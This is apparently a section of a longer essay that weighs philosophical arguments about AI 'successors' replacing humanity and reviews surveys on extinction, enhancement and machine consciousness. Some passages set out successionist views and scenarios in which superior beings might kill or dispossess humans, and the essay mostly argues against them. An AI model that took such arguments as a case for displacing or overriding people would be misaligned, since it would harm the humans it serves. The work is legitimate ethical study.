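Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) is a reply to critics of enhancement such as Francis Fukuyama, who warned that giving up the idea of a unique human dignity would be dangerous. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, which includes a right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence, which some people have far more of than others. He thinks posthumans could have both, and perhaps more excellence than any human. He argues that dignity depends on what a being is and can become, not on its ancestry, so it could belong to beings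 of "flesh or silicon".

Lee and George can accept nearly all of this, since they would respect rational extraterrestrials. Bostrom refutes only the claim that only humans can have dignity. A posthuman wiser and kinder than any of us might deserve more admiration, but it would not have a greater right to live, just as a saint has no greater right to live than her lazy brother.

Bostrom adds that Western societies have given full moral status to more and more people without taking it from those who already had it. He is right that extending respect to more people need not reduce it for others, although land and energy can run out. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that he borrows the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's account of dignity as a quality but ignores Kolnai's warnings about the kind of world Bostrom hopes for. This criticism concerns whether posthumans would be admirable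 and does not affect whether anyone may kill them.

Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, defends humans' standing against more capable beings without appealing to human nature. He treats personhood as a threshold. According to David DeGrazia's reply to his critics, *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), a being crosses Buchanan's threshold by being accountable for reasons. Everyone above the threshold has the same moral status, so a superintelligent machine would be a very capable person with the same status as any other.

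If Buchanan is right, Lee and George are wrong that worth based on an ability must come in degrees. John Rawls had compared equality to being inside a circle, where one point may be nearer the centre than another but both are equally inside. Lee and George answer that any level of ability we chose as the boundary would be arbitrary. A more serious problem is that newborns would fall outside the boundary.

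The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2014) describes two ways of treating unequal rationality. We could accept that it makes people unequal in one respect while they remain equal in another. Or we could treat differences in rationality above a threshold like differences in natural talent, which don't affect anyone's status but call for some redistribution. On the second view, the successors' superior intelligence might oblige them to give us more of the world's resources, the reverse of what Moravec predicted.

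McMahan suspects there could be a second threshold above ours. He imagines "supra-persons" who exceed us mentally by more than we exceed the highest animals. They might have capacities we lack altogether, such as experiencing other minds directly while reflecting on them. He finds the belief that we would still be their equals "too congenial to be true". Agar (2012) agrees that beings of higher status are possible and concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating them.

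McMahan illustrates what a higher status would mean. Suppose we may kill one innocent person only if that is the only way to save about 1,000 others from murder. He thinks it plausible that saving 900 supra-persons might then be enough, and that we might have to save 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing one supra-person. At that rate, killing eight billion human beings would be permissible only to save more than seven trillion supra-persons. Those supra-persons would also have to exist already and be in danger of murder, so his example doesn't support killing people so that better beings can come into existence.

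But the argument does not require the number to be 900. McMahan points out that most people would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save one human being. If supra-persons were as far above us in status as we think we are above chimpanzees, they might be entitled to do the same to us.

Lee and George's theory does not exclude a higher rank either. If a rational nature puts humans above animals, beings with a still higher nature might rank above humans. On their view, people are protected by the absolute rule that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent human being. McMahan rejects absolute rules because an act that barely counts as torture may be only trivially worse than one that falls just short. He is right that such boundaries can be arbitrary, but exterminating humanity would be a clear case of murder, so even a rule that allowed rare exceptions would forbid it.

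### What dignity forbids

On this argument, it is clearly wrong to kill people to make room for better beings, whatever the gain, but it is less clear whether it is wrong to dispossess them. Lee and George hold that it is always wrong to intentionally deprive innocent people of basic goods, but a machine industry could outbid people for farmland without intending anyone to starve. To condemn that, Lee and George have to rely on their broader principle that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us.

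MacIntyre complained that the post-war idea of dignity only specifies what people must not do. His example was freeing slaves and then leaving them in the condition slavery had reduced them to. Successors who spared our lives but took our land would do something similar. Feser answers that many people who appeal to dignity do think it requires positive help. That is true, but they need a theory of justice to work out how much help it requires and who should provide it.

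If successors were rational persons, dignity would protect them as well as humans. It would be wrong for humans and successors to treat each other as replaceable, and for successors to kill one another to make room for a newer model. Humans would still have no duty to build successors, because a being that does not exist has no dignity to respect.

### If everyone chose to stop having children

Suppose that artificial persons already live peacefully alongside humans, and that over several decades every human decides, without deception or pressure, not to have children. The artificial persons look after the last humans in comfortable old age and then inherit the Earth. Shiller recommends this kind of handover, but this example sets aside the question of whether his successors would be conscious.

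No one in this story has violated anybody's rights, since children who are never born have none. Nor can Lee and George complain that the world has lost the value those children would have had. They insist that people are not vehicles for value, which is why nobody may kill a child to have two more. The same principle implies that a couple who have no children are not wasting anything they owed to the world.

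Kant's philosophy does rule out giving up having children because we think ourselves worthless beside machines. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he said that people have a duty to themselves not to be servile, and that someone who makes himself a worm cannot complain when others step on him. But people who had no children because they preferred to spend their lives painting or travelling would not violate this duty. Respect for individual dignity therefore gives grounds for condemning one reason humanity might disappear, but not the disappearance itself.

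Comparing how good future lives would be does not help humanity's case either. McMahan finds it intuitive that we have no significant reason to create someone merely because that person would have a good life. But if one of two people is going to exist, he thinks we have a strong reason to choose the one whose life would be better. He is unsure whether these beliefs are consistent. If they are, the first implies that humanity need not continue, and the second suggests that if anyone is going to live on Earth in the future, it should be those whose lives would be best.

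Anyone who thinks the peaceful disappearance would be wrong therefore needs a further premise. One possibility is that the existence of humanity as a whole has value of its own. Kant wrote in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that without human beings the whole of creation would be a mere wilderness, with no final purpose. But he valued human beings in this way because they are moral, and moral successors would give creation a final purpose just as well. Jonas's rule that genuine human life must continue has the same weakness, unless we are unsure what the successors are like. Cohen's bias in favour of keeping valuable things does better, since it favours existing humanity even over an equally good substitute, but a large enough gain can outweigh it.

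Aquinas supplies the premise that the duty to have children belongs to humanity as a whole and not to each person. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he uses it to explain why nuns and monks are not breaking that duty. He compares humanity to an army in which some soldiers guard the camp, some carry the standards and others fight. All these tasks must be done, but no soldier has to do them all. On this view, each couple in the story might be blameless while humanity as a whole failed in its duty.

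This explains how the Church can honour celibacy and still want humanity to continue. The duty would allow humanity to become much smaller, as long as enough people had children. The comparison also raises the question of who imposed this duty on humanity. Aquinas was answering an objection that quoted God's command in Genesis to increase and multiply. Someone who does not believe in that command has to explain why a group must continue when none of its members wants it to.

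In the account of dignity that MacIntyre took from Aquinas and De Koninck, people have dignity because they share the purpose of knowing God and contributing to a common good. If so, humanity has work to do together and may not be free to abandon it. But artificial persons who could know and love God might carry on that work, unless God gave it to human beings in particular. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education say that God has called humans to a "unique role" in caring for the world. This is the kind of premise the argument needs, but it comes from faith.

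Accepting one of these premises would not justify forcing anyone to have children. A government that forced a woman to bear a child for the sake of the species would be using her as a means to humanity's survival. That would violate her dignity, just as sacrificing her for successors would.

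## Surveys and experiments on human extinction, enhancement and replacement

Philosophers disagree about whether it would be wrong for humanity to disappear peacefully. Psychologists have studied what other people think about extinction, but nearly always extinction in a catastrophe, with no successors. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of whether people would accept successors.

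### How bad people think extinction would be

Most people surveyed think human extinction would be bad. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether it would be bad or not bad, and 78% chose "bad". Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, let people answer "good", "bad" or "neither". In their two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, about two-thirds said that extinction within the next century would be bad, about a quarter said neither, and 7% said it would be good. A sample of 143 people in China gave similar answers.

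Schubert and his co-authors also tried to find out why people think extinction is bad, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst, but they may disagree about which gap is larger. Someone who counts deaths will choose the gap between the first two, while someone who cares most about humanity's future will choose the gap between the last two, because survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild. The researchers say that people who choose the second gap find extinction "uniquely bad".

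The researchers asked each of 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students one of several versions of the question. The table shows how many of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
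| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Humanity has a wonderful future if it survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without a prompt, most people think more about the victims than about the lost future. A reminder of the long term changes many answers, and the promise of a future "better than today in every conceivable way" changes most of them. Sterilisation had a clear effect in Britain, but its effect in America was too small to rule out chance.

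An AI successionist could argue from the last row that people mainly object to losing a good future, which successors might have instead of us. A defender of humanity could reply that the participants had read about a wonderful future for human beings. The results are consistent with both readings. Participants also read that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", whereas Moravec expected machines to carry on human culture. To learn how much people care about humanity itself, an experimenter would have to describe a future that keeps the culture and the happiness but has no humans.

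Participants in a study by Coleman and colleagues thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad. Most people apparently disagree, then, with Torres, who holds that all, or nearly all, the badness of extinction lies in the process of dying out. Participants' most strongly endorsed reasons included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Successors could preserve the progress, but it is less clear that they would count as the future generations participants had in mind.

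The welfare argument for successors also assumes that the world gets better when someone happy comes into existence. Schubert and his co-authors asked the 183 Americans whether it does, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better"). The average answer was 4.45, barely above the midpoint, so ordinary people only weakly support this assumption.

### How much the wording matters

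In one of Coleman and colleagues' two American samples, 63% of the 185 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when the other American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The difference suggests that people readily call an issue the highest priority when they don't have to rank it against others.

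The researchers then tried to change people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They asked everyone how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it deserved to be the top priority. Half the participants first answered the same question about a threat to a city of a million people. This lowered their median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not make them more willing to put extinction ahead of other problems.

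### Putting humans first

In *The Moral Standing of Animals* (2019), Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber developed a questionnaire to measure what philosophers had criticized as speciesism. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." Their scores changed little over four weeks and predicted how much they would give to help animals. Participants valued some species less than others even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about the animals' intelligence and capacity to feel.

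This supports Bernard Williams's observation that being human seems to work as a reason by itself. But people with high scores also tended to score higher on measures of racism, sexism and homophobia. Larry Page might have cited that correlation in his argument with Elon Musk, but it does not show that preferring humans is wrong, since a good attitude and a bad one can both appeal to the same kind of person. The questionnaire also covers only animals, which are less capable than we are. Someone who favours humans over pigs because humans are cleverer might side with a cleverer machine for the same reason, while another person with the same score would always side with humans.

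### Enhancing people

For *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults in November 2021 whether the widespread use of various technologies would be good or bad for society. Only 13% thought brain implants that help people process information faster would be good, and 56% thought they would be bad. Opinion was more favourable to editing babies' genes to greatly reduce their risk of serious disease, which 39% considered good and 30% bad. In both cases about three in ten were unsure.

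Americans who were highly committed to their religion were more likely than others to say that such techniques meddle with nature and cross a line. Pew measured commitment by habits such as prayer and attendance at services, so the difference does not show whether people were following their church's reasoning. The general public also disagrees with *Dignitas Personae* about which genetic changes are acceptable, since the document for now rejects all heritable ones. These answers concern changes to human beings, so someone could welcome all of those changes and still object to being replaced.

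### Minds in machines

Many of the moral arguments for successors depend on whether machines could feel anything. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems already had subjective experience and a 70% chance that they would by 2100. The public's medians were 5% and 60%.

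Most of the public thought a machine would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that a majority of researchers thought required it. If the researchers are right, a machine could outcompete people at demanding work without feeling anything, so its success would not show that its existence had any value for the machine itself.

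The public was also more willing than researchers (49% compared with 35%) to give AI systems with subjective experience "computing rights", which include access to energy. Humans and successors might one day compete for that energy. Both groups were divided over whether to protect the welfare of such systems for its own sake.

Faggella requires a worthy successor to be conscious, but surveys have found that many Americans oppose building conscious machines. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of a representative sample of 1,099 adults in late 2024 supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Earlier surveys in the same series found between 58% and 69% in favour, and Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) reported that 38% would give sentient AI legal rights. Dreksler and colleagues found less opposition, with 41% of the public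 agreeing that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience and 31% disagreeing. Among AI researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed.

The choice of sample matters too. Only 57% supported the ban among 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. This group was more liberal and better educated than the representative sample, and 36% had no religion, compared with 22% of the representative sample. Coleman and colleagues also recruited their US participants through Prolific, so their figures may not match the views of Americans as a whole, especially on a subject where religious belief might affect the answer.

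Specialists are more confident than the public that machines with minds are possible. Lucius Caviola and Brad Saad surveyed experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). According to PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the experts gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will create them. Caviola says only about 23% of the public think AI consciousness is possible. In the representative sample from 2024, 35% thought sentient AI was possible and 40% were unsure.

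*Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, by Will, Mitch and colleagues, reports a survey in which Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, asked 403 Americans about 16 AI-related concerns. AI suffering came last by a wide margin. Religious and spiritual people were more concerned about it than others, which may surprise readers who expect believers to share the view of Leo XIV, who denies that present systems feel joy or pain.

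### Fear and forecasts

In September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They were even more worried about people using AI to harm others. The 73% figure does not measure disapproval of succession, because someone might fear being killed by a bad successor but welcome a good one, or be sure that machines will never threaten anyone and still think it would be dreadful to hand the world over to them.

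The nearest thing to a survey question about replacement comes from a campaigning organisation, the Future of Life Institute. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) polled 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026, asking them to choose between opposing statements. The institute concluded that voters "reject the AI race focused on human replacement". But "replacement" could mean losing a job to a machine, and respondents choosing between a "pro-human" future and its opposite could not say that they would accept a worthy successor after a long and peaceful transition.

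Surveys of AI researchers also mostly collect predictions. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, who together gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. A majority thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, Katja Grace reports in *TIME*. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so researchers might now give earlier dates, but even an updated forecast would not show how many of them share Sutton's approval of succession.

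### What podcast guests argue

*Why They Disagree* maps the reasons people give for their opinions, rather than counting the opinions as surveys do. It uses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, in which prominent guests talk at length about technology. The version revised in September 2026 covers nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI. Two models then separately broke each summary into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises, and a third model compared their work and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects.

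The researchers grouped similar arguments about extinction under five questions, including whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. They found 20 optimistic chains of reasoning on that question and 16 pessimistic ones. The most common pessimistic argument, in seven chains from six speakers, was that AI will make humans obsolete and become the successor species. The most common optimistic argument, in six chains from five speakers, was that AI will save humanity from threats such as nuclear war and engineered diseases.

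One guest can contribute several chains, and many of the optimists expect humanity to survive, so these counts do not mean that 20 people favour succession and 16 oppose it. Fridman chose the guests and the subjects he discussed with them, so the counts also do not show how common a view is in the AI industry. An argument that appears only once may have millions of supporters.

The labels also need care, because optimistic and pessimistic speakers sometimes make much the same forecast and differ only over whether it is consoling. In four of the optimistic chains, speakers say that machines could carry life and the human legacy beyond the Earth even if biological humans die. In two pessimistic chains, speakers also predict that machines will outlast us in space, but they treat this as a loss.

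Across the whole debate about extinction, however, values caused relatively little of the disagreement. When the models compared optimists with pessimists, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements concerned forecasts or causes, such as how quickly AI will improve and whether people can control it, and only 11% concerned what is good or bad. So podcast guests mostly argue about whether machines will displace us, and say much less about whether that would be acceptable.

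The method may miss conflicts over values, because speakers often leave their values unstated and the models have to infer them. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the chains with the models' summaries rather than the original interviews, so they would not have noticed if a summary had left something out.

### How far opinions count as moral evidence

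Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people find obvious, and surveys can test these claims. Parfit predicted that most people would see a larger gap between no catastrophe and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction, and he was right. A good international survey could test the Second Vatican Council's claim that almost everyone, believer or not, regards human beings as the centre of all things on earth.

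Experiments can also show what an intuition depends on. If people changed their minds because the answers came in a different order, their judgment would deserve less trust. Telling people in the extinction experiment that the future would be wonderful is different, because it gives them a relevant fact. It is reasonable to think that losing a good future is worse than losing a bad one.

However, no survey can establish that a successor would be worth more than a human being. In many societies a poll would once have found a majority in favour of slavery, which was still wrong. Asking better-informed or more thoughtful people does not solve the problem. Schubert and colleagues found that participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad, but someone can reason carefully from a false belief about what matters. For the same reason,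 a survey could not prove or refute the Church's claim that human beings have inherent dignity, however many respondents believed it.

### The question a survey should ask

No good survey seems to have asked people directly whether they would accept successors. A useful question would describe a particular future, since "Should AI replace humanity?" invites people to imagine anything from a massacre to a gentle retirement. It might read:

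"Over the next two hundred years, people freely choose to have fewer children, until no human beings remain. Conscious artificial beings carry on human knowledge and culture, and live happy lives. Would this be better than, worse than or as good as a future in which human beings continue and are equally happy?"

Anyone who answered "worse" would be valuing humanity for its own sake, since the two futures contain the same happiness and culture. The researchers could then describe the successors as happier and see whether people changed their minds. This would measure how many people share G. A. Cohen's bias towards keeping valuable things, and how much extra happiness it would take to overcome it.

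Other participants should read versions in which the successors feel nothing, they force people to give way, or human culture disappears. Combining these three changes in every way would produce eight versions. With 300 people answering each, or 2,400 in all, researchers could measure the average effect of each change to within about four percentage points. They would also need to ask separately whether people expect such a future and whether anyone ought to bring it about, so that they don't confuse a prediction with approval or a prescription.

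Sutton wants any succession to be voluntary, so the survey should also ask whether people would agree to it for themselves and their families. Even if 90% said yes, they could not consent for the other 10%.
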